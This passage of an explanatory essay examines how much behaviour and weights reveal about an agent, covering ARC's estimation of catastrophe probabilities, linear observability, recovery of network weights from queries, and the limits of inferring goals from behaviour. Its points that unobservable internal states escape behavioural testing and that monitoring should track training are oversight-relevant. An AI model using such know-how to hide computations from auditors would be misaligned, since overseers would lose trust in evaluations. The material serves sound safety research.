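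A more serious problem for larger networks is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a simplified account of a network leaves out 100 effects, each of which changes the output by at most 0.01. A proof that uses no other information about these effects must allow for a total error of 1. If the effects are independent and as often positive as negative, the total is more likely to be around 0.1. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. Their models had one layer and lacked the multilayer perceptron blocks that standard transformers contain.

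### Estimating behaviour without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to replace worst-case proofs with good estimates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random testing can with the same amount of computation. The output could be a score from a second program that marks each action as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The average would then be the probability of catastrophe.

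ARC illustrates the potential gain with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to observe this, whereas about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. The assumption of independence has to come from understanding the network. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

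ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is derived from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but illustrates it with a program that outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tried, although a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average of 0. A statistician who had drawn those inputs at random would estimate an average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the hundred known outputs but still assign an average of 0 to the rest, until someone supplied a structural reason to do otherwise. ARC conjectures that there is always an explanation short enough to make such an estimator competitive with sampling, though that explanation could be as long as the network's list of weights and just as unreadable to people.

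So far, the clearest success concerns multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are networks made of plain layers like the thermostat's, with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, assume that the inputs follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). For a single ReLU with an input z of this kind, a formula gives the average immediately:

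$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, z)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

Ten thousand random trials would give the same number with a typical error of about 0.006.

In a network, the algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. Multiplying by the weights changes the means and the correlations between units in a simple way. The ReLUs are harder to handle because their outputs no longer follow a normal distribution, so the algorithm tracks cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. If the algorithm keeps cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows.

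Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error ε², their best version takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers networks that use polynomials in place of ReLUs. In experiments on ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the best versions were less efficient than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. A few operations that add little to the count took up most of the running time, but the researchers expect better code to fix this.

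The method does particularly well with rare events. In one test, the researchers changed the last layer so that the average output became a small probability. Using as much computation as 5,695 random trials, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. By comparison, a tester who saw no failures in 5,695 trials could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 1,900.

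The tester's bound holds for any agent, provided that her trials come from the right distribution, but the cumulant method's accuracy is an average over networks with random weights. The method could still make a large error on a particular network, such as one whose weights someone has chosen so that it behaves like a combination lock. Trained weights aren't random either, and Wu and colleagues list both trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that this may be because its guarantees don't cover partly trained networks.

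In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer of weights. In June 2026, it announced a public contest to improve its methods for random networks and described the estimation problem for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the contest's second phase closes on 17 October 2026, and the organisers were still evaluating first-phase entries when the second phase opened.

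Even a much better estimator might not work on every set of finished weights. Under assumptions about which problems are hard, cryptographers have shown that the full text of some programs gives an efficient reader no useful advantage over querying them. In an overview of ARC's research, one of its staff gives this as a reason to monitor a network throughout its training and record each structure as it forms in the weights. He admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it. The plan also requires more than white-box access, because an auditor given only the finished network has no record of how its weights formed.

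## Does behaviour determine the program behind it?

Different programs can have the same policy, so an investigator who knows everything an agent will do may still not know how it does it. Here are three programs with the thermostat's policy, where x is the reading in whole degrees:

```
# A: a comparison
output(1 if x < 21 else 0)

# B: a lookup table
table = {18:1, 19:1, 20:1, 21:0, 22:0, 23:0, 24:0}
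output(table[x])

# C: a comparison after a discarded computation
cost = 3 * (24 - x)
output(1 if x < 21 else 0)
```

Program C computes a cost and never uses it. A programmer could add any number of unused computations, so infinitely many programs have the thermostat's policy. An investigator who could time the replies or measure power consumption might tell some of them apart, but those measurements go beyond black-box access.

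The differences matter when someone changes the device or its surroundings. If a fault changes the 21 in program A to 12, the heater never comes on, whereas a fault in one entry of program B affects only one reading. If a new sensor reports 20.5 degrees, A turns the heater on, but B stops with an error because its table has no such entry. Program C shows that an agent can work something out without ever acting on it, and its behaviour does not reveal this.

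### What a linear system can hide

For linear systems, engineers know exactly how much behaviour reveals. Such a system has a state x(t), a list of numbers that changes at each step, an input u(t) and an output y(t):

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t)$$

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, asked what an engineer can infer about a system that starts at rest from its response to a sharp pulse at each input. Because the system is linear, these responses determine its output for every other input signal.

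Kalman found that a system's responses determine only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. A state is controllable if some sequence of inputs can move it from any value to any other. It is observable if the inputs and outputs over time determine its value. Kalman wrote about systems that change continuously, but Willems (2008), in *Linear State Space Systems & Realization Theory*, notes the same tests and decompositions apply to systems that change in steps.

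Here is a system with two internal variables:

$$x_1(t+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1(t) + u(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = 2x_2(t) + u(t), \qquad y(t) = x_1(t)$$

The second variable doubles at each step and never reaches the output. If both variables start at zero and the engineer gives a single input of 1 at step 0, this happens:

| Step | x₁, which is also the output | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
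| 3 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 11 | about 0.001 | 1,024 |
| 31 | about 0.000000001 | about 1.07 billion |

The engineer sees the system settle down. A system with only the first variable would give the same outputs as this one for any inputs she tried.

To test for observability, the engineer can stack the rows C and CA, which here are (1, 0) and (½, 0). The state is observable only if these rows have rank 2, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. Here the second column contains only zeros, so the rank is 1 and the state is not observable. The test for controllability uses the columns B and AB, which are (1, 1) and (½, 2). These are not multiples of each other, so she could steer both variables to any values in two steps, even though she couldn't tell from the outputs that the second variable existed.

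The opposite can also happen. Suppose x₂ still doubles at each step but receives no input, and the output is x₁ + x₂. If x₂ starts at exactly zero, it stays there and has no effect, so tests that start with the system at rest would miss it. If it starts at one millionth, it adds about 1 to the output after 20 steps.

A real voltage or temperature can't double forever. Eventually a component would burn out or reach its limit, and the equations under which the variable stayed hidden might no longer hold. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, complained of many inaccurate stability analyses and blamed them on engineers who hadn't accounted for every mode of a system's response.

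Even the visible part has more than one description. Kalman proved that the smallest systems with a given set of responses all have the same number of variables, and that any two of them differ only by a fixed change of coordinates. If S is an invertible table of constants, an engineer can describe the state by z = Sx instead of x, and the new constants are

$$(A,\ B,\ C) \;\longrightarrow\; (SAS^{-1},\ SB,\ CS^{-1}).$$

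A heating controller might keep track of the temperatures of the room and the walls. Another could store their sum and difference instead and produce the same outputs. So behaviour can show that a controller needs at least two variables, but not that one of them is the temperature of the walls. An engineer who wants to label a variable that way needs some other reason, such as knowledge of how the manufacturer builds its controllers.

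### Choosing among equivalent programs

Armstrong's post lists three ways to choose when several programs fit the same behaviour. The first, which he finds in system identification, is to use whatever works for the purpose. For example, matrix mechanics and wave mechanics look very different but are equivalent formulations of quantum mechanics, and physicists can use whichever makes a problem easier. A thermostat maker who wants customers to change the set temperature would choose program A, because one number controls that temperature. Someone who wants to adjust each reading separately would choose B. This method assumes that the investigator knows her purpose in advance and that any program that serves it will do. Two engineers with different purposes can reasonably choose different programs for the same device, so their choices aren't evidence of what is inside it.

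The second way is grey-box modelling, in which the investigator fixes a class of models in advance. If the investigator assumes, as the lodger did, that the device has a single whole-degree cut-off, the seven readings leave only one candidate, 21. But the investigator would get the same answer, with a perfect fit, if the device contained the lookup table. A unique answer within a class therefore doesn't confirm that the program belongs to that class.

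The third way is to prefer the simplest program, which usually means the shortest. In the programming language Python, a comparison and a table for the thermostat can look like this:

```
print(int(x<21))
print("1110000"[x-18])
```

The first line has 16 characters and the second has 22. If the sensor reported hundredths of a degree from 18 to 24, the table would need 601 digits, but the comparison would stay the same length. Program C is always longer than A, so preferring short programs removes useless computations.

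Which program is shortest can depend on the language. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, the lengths K of the shortest programs for a policy f satisfy

$$|K_U(f) - K_V(f)| \le c,$$

where c depends on the two languages but not on f. The reason is that a programmer can write an interpreter for one language in the other and reuse it for every program. For a policy that needs millions of characters, c may hardly matter. For the thermostat, it could easily exceed the six characters between the comparison and the table, so a language with convenient tables could reverse the order. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, because some of the shorter candidates may run forever and no algorithm can identify all of those.

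Armstrong considers simplicity very effective for inferring a program from behaviour, though not for inferring an agent's goals. His view of programs seems right if the investigator wants a compact program that predicts untried inputs well. But using simplicity to identify the program actually inside the agent also requires assuming that whatever produced the agent tends to produce short programs. Software that people have patched for twenty years usually contains code that no longer does anything, and an investigator who always chooses the shortest program will be wrong about every agent with such code.

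### When outputs determine the weights

For neural networks, the investigator often has a natural class of models. She may know or guess the architecture (the number of layers, the number of units in each and how they connect) and want to find the weights. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about nonlinear versions of his problem. Mathematicians have since proved that the outputs of some neural networks determine their weights almost completely.

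"Almost" is necessary because some changes to the weights never affect the output. The thermostat network computes

$$y = \max(0,\ 21 - x) - \max(0,\ 20 - x).$$

The network's output stays the same if we swap the two units, or if we triple the first unit's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weight by three, because ⅓ max(0, 63 − 3x) equals max(0, 21 − x). Both operations preserve the output of any ReLU network if the scaling factor is positive. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) calls networks that differ only in these ways "observationally equivalent". A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and each unit can have any positive scale, but all the resulting networks do essentially the same arithmetic.

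The first uniqueness theorems covered networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of the ReLU. A tanh unit can't be rescaled in this way, but since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit doesn't change the network's outputs. Héctor Sussmann proved that, for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) and no superfluous units, the outputs determine the weights, except for these sign changes and the order of the units. Fefferman and Markel's *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* extended uniqueness to any number of layers and showed that the outputs also determine the architecture.

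Fefferman and Markel's proof treats the input t as a complex number. If a first-layer unit computes tanh(½(wt + θ)), its output becomes infinite at equally spaced points in the complex plane, called poles. The distance between neighbouring poles is 2π/|w|, so a weight of 2 gives a spacing of π. The poles of each later layer pile up around the poles of the layer before it. The proof starts with all the points where the network's output breaks down, keeps only those where others pile up, and repeats this until none remain. The number of rounds is the number of layers, and the spacing of the points at each stage gives the weights. The outputs therefore contain this information, but an investigator with ordinary measurements can't directly test complex inputs.

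The theorem requires that no weight or constant be zero and that the constants within a layer differ in absolute value. It also requires that the ratio of two weights from the same unit to different units in the next layer not equal a fraction whose denominator is at most 100 times the square of the number of units in that next layer. Weights chosen at random from a continuous range meet these conditions with probability 1. But Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, point out that practitioners would hardly consider such networks typical, because the conditions require every possible connection to be present. Compression can also violate the conditions. If a developer stores a layer's weights as whole numbers from −127 to 127 times a shared scale, every ratio is a fraction with a denominator within that limit. The outputs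 might still determine the weights, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

Some exceptions are unavoidable. If two units have identical incoming weights and constants, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so 0.5 and 0.5 give the same result as 500 and −499. Vlačić and Bölcskei call such units clones. They also show that excluding clones isn't always enough. Let ρ be a ReLU that also stops rising at 1. Then for every z,

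$$\rho(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(2z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(2z - 1) = 0.$$

A network that passes its result through these three units and adds their outputs in this way always outputs zero, whatever it computed earlier. An investigator who sees only zeros can't tell how many layers came before, so those layers are much like the discarded computation in program C.

### Folds in a ReLU network

The output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at folds, and a fold occurs where some unit switches on or off. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, used these folds to prove a uniqueness theorem. It covers architectures with at least two inputs and one output, in which no layer is wider than the one before and each hidden layer has at least two units. For every such architecture, they constructed a network whose outputs determine its weights up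 to reordering and positive rescaling. (The theorem excludes a negligible set of degenerate rivals.)

The theorem implies that no other operation on the weights preserves the output of every network with that architecture. Some individual networks may still not be identifiable. If a network's folds rarely cross one another, for instance, it may be impossible to tell which layer each fold comes from. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives sufficient conditions for a particular deep network's outputs to determine its weights.

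The thermostat network has only one input, so Phuong and Lampert's theorem doesn't cover it, and it does have another solution. If the output unit may add a constant, the formula

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ x - 20) + \max(0,\ x - 21)$$

gives the same output at every temperature. In the original network, each unit comes on when the room is cold, but here each comes on when it is warm. Neither reordering nor positive rescaling turns one network into the other. The second solution exists because the slopes of the two original units cancel exactly, which would be an unlikely coincidence in a trained network. Still, an investigator who wanted to label a unit as a "cold detector" would find no support for that label in the outputs.

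Other ambiguities don't depend on coincidence. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) describes a weight between two units that are never on at the same time. Suppose the earlier unit is on only below 10 degrees and the later one only above 25. Below 10 degrees, a small change to the weight changes the later unit's input, but not enough to turn that unit on. Above 10 degrees, the earlier unit outputs zero, so the weight has no effect. The weight's exact value therefore can't be determined from the output, and this remains true if the other weights change slightly.

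The thermostat network has six weights, but each of its two units can be rescaled without changing the output, so small changes to the weights can alter the output in only four independent ways. If one unit were off at every reading, there would be only two. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) defines this count precisely and shows that it varies among networks with the same architecture. An investigator therefore can't tell from the number of weights alone how many facts about them the outputs reveal.

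### Recovering the weights in practice

Rolnick and Körding also developed a method for finding the weights with nothing but queries:

1. Query the network at points along a line through the space of inputs, and use a binary search to find where the slope of the output changes. At each of these points, some unit switches on or off.
2. Make more queries near each point to find the direction of the fold there. With two inputs, a fold looks locally like a straight line.
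3. Check points on the same straight line far away. If the fold continues there without bending, it belongs to a unit in the first layer, and its equation gives that unit's incoming weights. For example, a fold along 2a − b + 3 = 0, where a and b are the inputs, gives weights in the ratio 2 to −1 and a constant of 3 on the same scale. The sign is still unknown.
4. Follow the remaining folds to where they cross the folds of earlier layers. They bend at these crossings, and the amount of bending gives the weight between the two units. Comparing several crossings also settles the signs from the previous layer.

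They proved that, apart from a negligible set of exceptions, the method recovers a fully connected network of any depth if the folds of every two connected units cross and each fold separates pieces with different slopes. If every layer has the same width, they expect recovering the first layer to take only slightly more queries than the layer has weights.

Their experiments recovered less than the theorem covers. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, to very high accuracy. Some of the networks were untrained, some had learned to recognise handwritten digits, and others had memorised 1,000 random points. In the first-layer experiments, the width of the first layer varied, but the other layers were only ten units wide. In the second-layer experiments, the method sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights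 but still found the others.

*Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) lists scale and complex architectures as limitations of Rolnick and Körding's method. Rolnick and Körding say that a network's owner can defeat it by adding noise to the outputs. The method is also harder to apply to a chatbot, because its inputs are words and a tester can't move smoothly along a line between two of them. A chatbot also normally replies with sampled text instead of exact numbers, although some services return probabilities too, which disclose more.

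Precision matters even for the thermostat network. If the investigator can try only whole degrees, the formula

$$y = 2\max(0,\ 20.7 - x) - 2\max(0,\ 20.2 - x)$$

gives the same seven answers as the original, with folds in different places. At 20.5 degrees the two networks give 0.4 and 0.5, so a single extra reading would tell them apart, but there are many other candidates. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) studies when a finite number of samples can determine the weights up to reordering and rescaling.

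More queries don't help if the differences are too small to measure. For example, two units that come on below 21 and below 21.000001 degrees aren't clones, so exact outputs would reveal their outgoing weights. But if those weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 500 and −499, the output changes by at most about 0.0005, and a tester who sees three decimal places may not notice. Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that for many activation functions, including the clipped ReLU above, there is another function, as close to the original as one likes, that makes every clone-free network identifiable up to the order of its units. The clipped ReLU itself doesn't make every such network identifiable, so whether the outputs determine the weights can depend on differences in the activation function that no instrument could detect.

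### After the weights are known

Suppose that an investigator uses the outputs to recover the thermostat network and gets these weights:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{3}\max(0,\ 63 - 3x) - 2\max(0,\ 10 - \tfrac{1}{2}x)$$

This is a complete success by the standard of the theorems, since the network is the original with its units rescaled. The investigator now has white-box access to a copy, but she still has to infer the algorithm from the weights. This is slightly harder than with the original six weights, because she has to divide 63 by 3 and 10 by ½ to get 21 and 20.

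The sizes of the activations can also mislead her about how much more one unit matters than the other. At 18 degrees, the first unit's activation is 9 and the second's is 1, but in the original network they are 3 and 2. The outgoing weights compensate for the difference, so she can't tell from the outputs which scale the real device uses. To compare the units' effects on the output, she has to multiply each activation by its outgoing weight, which gives 3 and −2 in both networks.

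## Can behaviour alone reveal an agent's goals and beliefs?

An investigator who has the thermostat's policy can predict when it will turn on the heater, but she may also want to know its goal and its beliefs about the room. She needs the goal to build a better device, because copying the policy would also copy any mistakes in it. If the owner installs a stronger heater, a cleverer controller's behaviour will depend on its beliefs about the new heater. Goals and beliefs are at the top of Armstrong's order, so inferring them from behaviour means going from the lowest level to the highest without learning the algorithm in between. How much she can infer depends on what she already knows about the agent.

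### Starting from the policy alone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, divide an agent into two parts. Its reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. Its planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with a policy π if together they produce it:

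$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the investigator already knows π completely, so she can learn nothing more by watching the agent. They then ask which pairs are compatible with π.

For the thermostat, suppose that in an hour the room warms by two degrees with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off, but always stays between 18 and 24 degrees. Suppose the reward is higher the closer the room ends the hour to 21. At 20 degrees, turning the heater on leads to 22, one degree from the target, and leaving it off leads to 19, two degrees away, so a planner that picks the action with the higher reward turns it on. At 21 degrees, the choice is between 23 and 20, so the planner leaves it off. Repeating the comparison at the other five readings gives exactly the thermostat's policy.

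Other pairs give that policy as well. In this table, d is the room's distance from 21 degrees in an hour's time, which is never more than 3:

| Agent | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | −d/3, so closer to 21 is better | picks the action with the higher reward |
| Minimiser | d/3, so further from 21 is better | picks the action with the lower reward |
| Indifferent agent | 0 for everything | turns the heater on below 21, whatever the reward |

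The minimiser wants the room to be as far from 21 degrees as possible but always chooses the worse action for that goal, so it behaves just like the maximiser at every reading.

For every policy π and every reward R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, let p produce π whatever reward it receives, as the indifferent agent's planner does. The table is therefore also compatible with a thermostat whose goal is to keep the room at 24 degrees, if its planner ignores that goal. Behaviour rules out some combinations of reward and planner, such as a thermostat that has this goal and is good at achieving it, but it doesn't rule out any reward by itself.

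The planner in this proof ignores its reward but still predicts the behaviour perfectly, so an investigator who rejects it as implausible must be relying on something other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

The theorem matters partly because a wrong guess about the reward can do serious harm. Suppose an assistant acts on the investigator's guess in a new environment, where the situations and actions are the same but the consequences may differ. Its regret is how far its total reward falls short of the best possible total, measured by the agent's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that whatever policy the assistant follows, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

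To see why, take the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies. Say the best policy scores 10 and the worst −10. If the assistant scores 4, its regret is 6. If the true reward is the negative of this one, the best possible score is still 10 but the assistant scores −4, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for any policy, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. Observing the original agent doesn't help, because both rewards are compatible with what it did.

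This result concerns the worst case, and it doesn't imply that a typical guess would be as harmful. An investigator can set that case aside if she is confident that people don't want the exact opposite of what they seem to want. The theorem shows only that she couldn't have got this confidence from their behaviour.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several programs fit the same behaviour, choosing the shortest is a reasonable way to predict behaviour on untried inputs, but it works badly for choosing a planner and a reward. A program for any compatible pair must reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The indifferent agent comes close to this minimum because its description is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does and 0 for anything else also comes close.

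A realistic account of a person would be longer because it would have to describe what she wants, how she plans and where she goes wrong, as well as reproduce everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such an account is longer than the degenerate ones if the pattern of her mistakes is complicated even given her policy. Their proof would fail if a short program could work out the mistakes from the policy, but they give no reason to expect such a program, and the same policy is compatible with many different accounts of which actions were mistakes.

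The three thermostats can also be written as short tests in Python. If x is the reading, the room will be x − 19 degrees from the target with the heater on and x − 22 with it off, ignoring the signs. (The limits at 18 and 24 don't change any of the choices.)

```
x<21                      # indifferent agent
abs(x-19)<abs(x-22)       # minimiser: less distance
-abs(x-19)>-abs(x-22)     # maximiser: more closeness
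```

These have 4, 19 and 21 characters. Someone who always preferred the shortest test would choose the indifferent agent. If she insisted on an agent with a real goal, she would choose the one that hates 21 degrees and keeps failing to avoid it. The two-character difference between the minimiser and the maximiser comes only from the notation, but length offers no better way to choose between them, because negating both the planner and the reward adds only a minus sign or two.

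In a blog post about the same result, Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button. Whenever an outsider presses a control, the agent switches to a second button, or back to the first. Perhaps it wants the first button pressed, and the control is like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants the second one pressed, and the control frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the control may change which button it enjoys pressing. All three accounts fit, even though the description covers the agent's whole algorithm. In an introductory note to the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that the proof about simplicity is specific to program length. He thinks it suggests, but does not prove, that the methods machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models would fail in the same way.

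Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the investigator needs what they call normative assumptions to distinguish between pairs of planner and reward that predict the same behaviour. In their example, a child at a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, curses, blushes and looks at the floor. The curse is itself just behaviour, and a planner that ignores its reward could produce it. But an investigator who assumes that embarrassment is a sign of having missed a goal can conclude that the child wanted to spell the word correctly. Given such assumptions, simplicity becomes useful again, because it's simpler to suppose that most embarrassment means the same thing than to interpret each case separately.

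### When the planner and the environment are known

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. (Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to a policy.) Most attempts to infer goals this way make a strong assumption about the planner, usually that the agent chooses optimally, or optimally with random errors. This assumption rules out the indifferent agent and the minimiser. The investigator also needs to know how each action changes the environment, though she can often estimate this from long observation.

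Many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. A constant reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to a question Kalman asked in 1964 about systems that minimise a cost. It also describes an early machine-learning method from 2000, in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal and then picked the one that most clearly favours it over the alternatives. This gives a single answer, but the agent's real reward may not favour its policy so clearly.

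An optimal agent's behaviour reveals only which action it ranks highest, not by how much. Cao and colleagues therefore study an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so the frequencies show how strongly it prefers one action to another. But they don't determine the reward. A reward function for the thermostat's seven readings and two actions consists of 14 numbers. The policy supplies only seven (the probability of turning the heater on at each reading), which leaves seven undetermined.

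The missing numbers are the values of the states, meaning how much total reward the agent can expect from each one. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever values v(s) the investigator picks, exactly one reward function fits both them and the policy:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ is the weight of the bonus for unpredictability. The next state is s′, and the discount factor γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The terms with v work like a payment and a refund. The agent receives v(s) in its current state and pays γ times the value of the next one. On the next step it gets this payment back, reduced by discounting to the same amount. Over a whole sequence of states, the terms add up to

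$$v(s_0) - \gamma v(s_1) + \gamma\big[v(s_1) - \gamma v(s_2)\big] + \dots = v(s_0).$$

Only the value of the starting state is left, and the agent can't change that, so its choices stay the same.

The investigator can't separate what the agent enjoys now from what it expects to enjoy later. A man who walks to work through a park may like the park, or he may want to reach the bakery on the other side. Cao and colleagues note that many popular methods tacitly treat the agent as short-sighted. Such a method would attribute the man's route entirely to his liking the park.

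The obvious test is to see what he does if the bakery moves. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines it up to an added constant, and so does observing it with two different discount factors. The payments explain why. If the discount factor changes from γ to γ′, the refund no longer matches the payment, and the sum becomes

$$v(s_0) + (\gamma' - \gamma)\big[v(s_1) + \gamma' v(s_2) + \dots\big].$$

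This depends on where the agent goes, unless v is the same in every state. A wrong choice of v would therefore predict the wrong behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the two sets of observations as coming from two experts who want the same thing but work in different environments. Some pairs of environments are too similar to identify the reward. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward remains ambiguous if some non-trivial set of payments cancels in both environments.

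The result also depends on which variables the reward can include. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends on the current state and the action. In 1999, Ng and colleagues considered rewards that can also depend on the next state. They showed that certain added rewards of this kind leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, so watching an optimal agent with a fixed discount factor in more environments would never reveal them. The term "partial identifiability", from the title of *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), suits these cases, where evidence narrows the set of possible rewards but doesn't reduce it to one.

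Observing more environments helps much less if the investigator assumes the wrong planner. Suppose the bakery moves and the man still walks through the park. An investigator who assumes that he plans well will conclude that he likes the park, but he may just be walking there out of habit. People repeat the same mistakes, so she can't average them out as she could random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that ambiguity about the planner may remain however many tasks the investigator observes.

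An investigator can compromise by allowing a short list of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues inferred the preferences of simulated agents choosing between vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut stores. The six possible planners included a "naïve" one, which doesn't foresee that a nearby doughnut store can divert it from its long-term plan. The method performed decently, but the list included no agents that work against their own preferences. Even so, some of the results had the form "either the agent chooses very randomly or it is naïve". Very random choices can equally come from an agent that hardly cares which restaurant it visits, so such a result narrows the possible combinations of planner and reward but doesn't determine either one.

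### When the goals are known

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model of the environment to find the agent's goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead use a policy and the agent's goals to find a model of the environment. Their agent accepts instructions, so its policy takes a goal as input as well as the history so far. The investigator can give it any goal and observe its first action.

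Suppose that a robot looks after an old boiler, and that pressing the ignition lights it with a probability of 0.7. To find this number, the investigator gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then try the ignition ten times and have it work at most k times;
- press a blue button, then try the ignition ten times and have it work more than k times.

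The robot can't influence whether the ignition works, so it does best by choosing the likelier outcome. Its first button press shows which one that is.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red |

As k rises, the robot switches from blue to red at 7. The investigator concludes that 7 is about the middle of the distribution and estimates the probability as 7/10. She doesn't have to watch any ignitions, because she needs only the first press for each k.

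Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate δ. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Depth is the number of sub-goals in a sequence. In the example, the first button press is one sub-goal and each attempt at the ignition is two (reaching the boiler and pressing the ignition, then getting the required result). N attempts therefore have a depth of 2N + 1. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would still have to switch buttons at k = 7, because the wrong button reduces its chance of success by more than a third at both k = 6 and k = 7.

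With more attempts, the chances on either side of the middle are closer together, and an imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate P̂ of a transition probability P from goals of maximum depth n satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51, which allows 25 attempts. Depth 5,001 allows 2,500 attempts, a hundred times as many, and lowers the bound tenfold to about 0.0105. Even for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the bound at this depth is about 0.03.

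The theorem gives little assurance, however, about an agent's knowledge of rare events such as accidents. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound at depth 5,001 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.0007, or two-thirds of the probability itself. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not learn such transitions at all.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and probabilities that do not change over time. It also assumes that the agent can see the current state and does not choose actions at random. The competence requirement covers every goal up to the given depth, although the proof uses only a small selection of them.

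Richens and colleagues also tested agents that fell short of that requirement. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing, but a simplified version of the method still worked. At a goal depth of 50, its average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. Deeper goals hardly improved the estimates for the least-trained agents, presumably because the estimates were already about as accurate as the agents' own knowledge of the environment. However, the researchers had built all these agents to plan with an explicit model, which the method did not access. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour can reveal an existing model, but it doesn't test whether agents of another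 design acquire one.

### How much knowledge does competence require?

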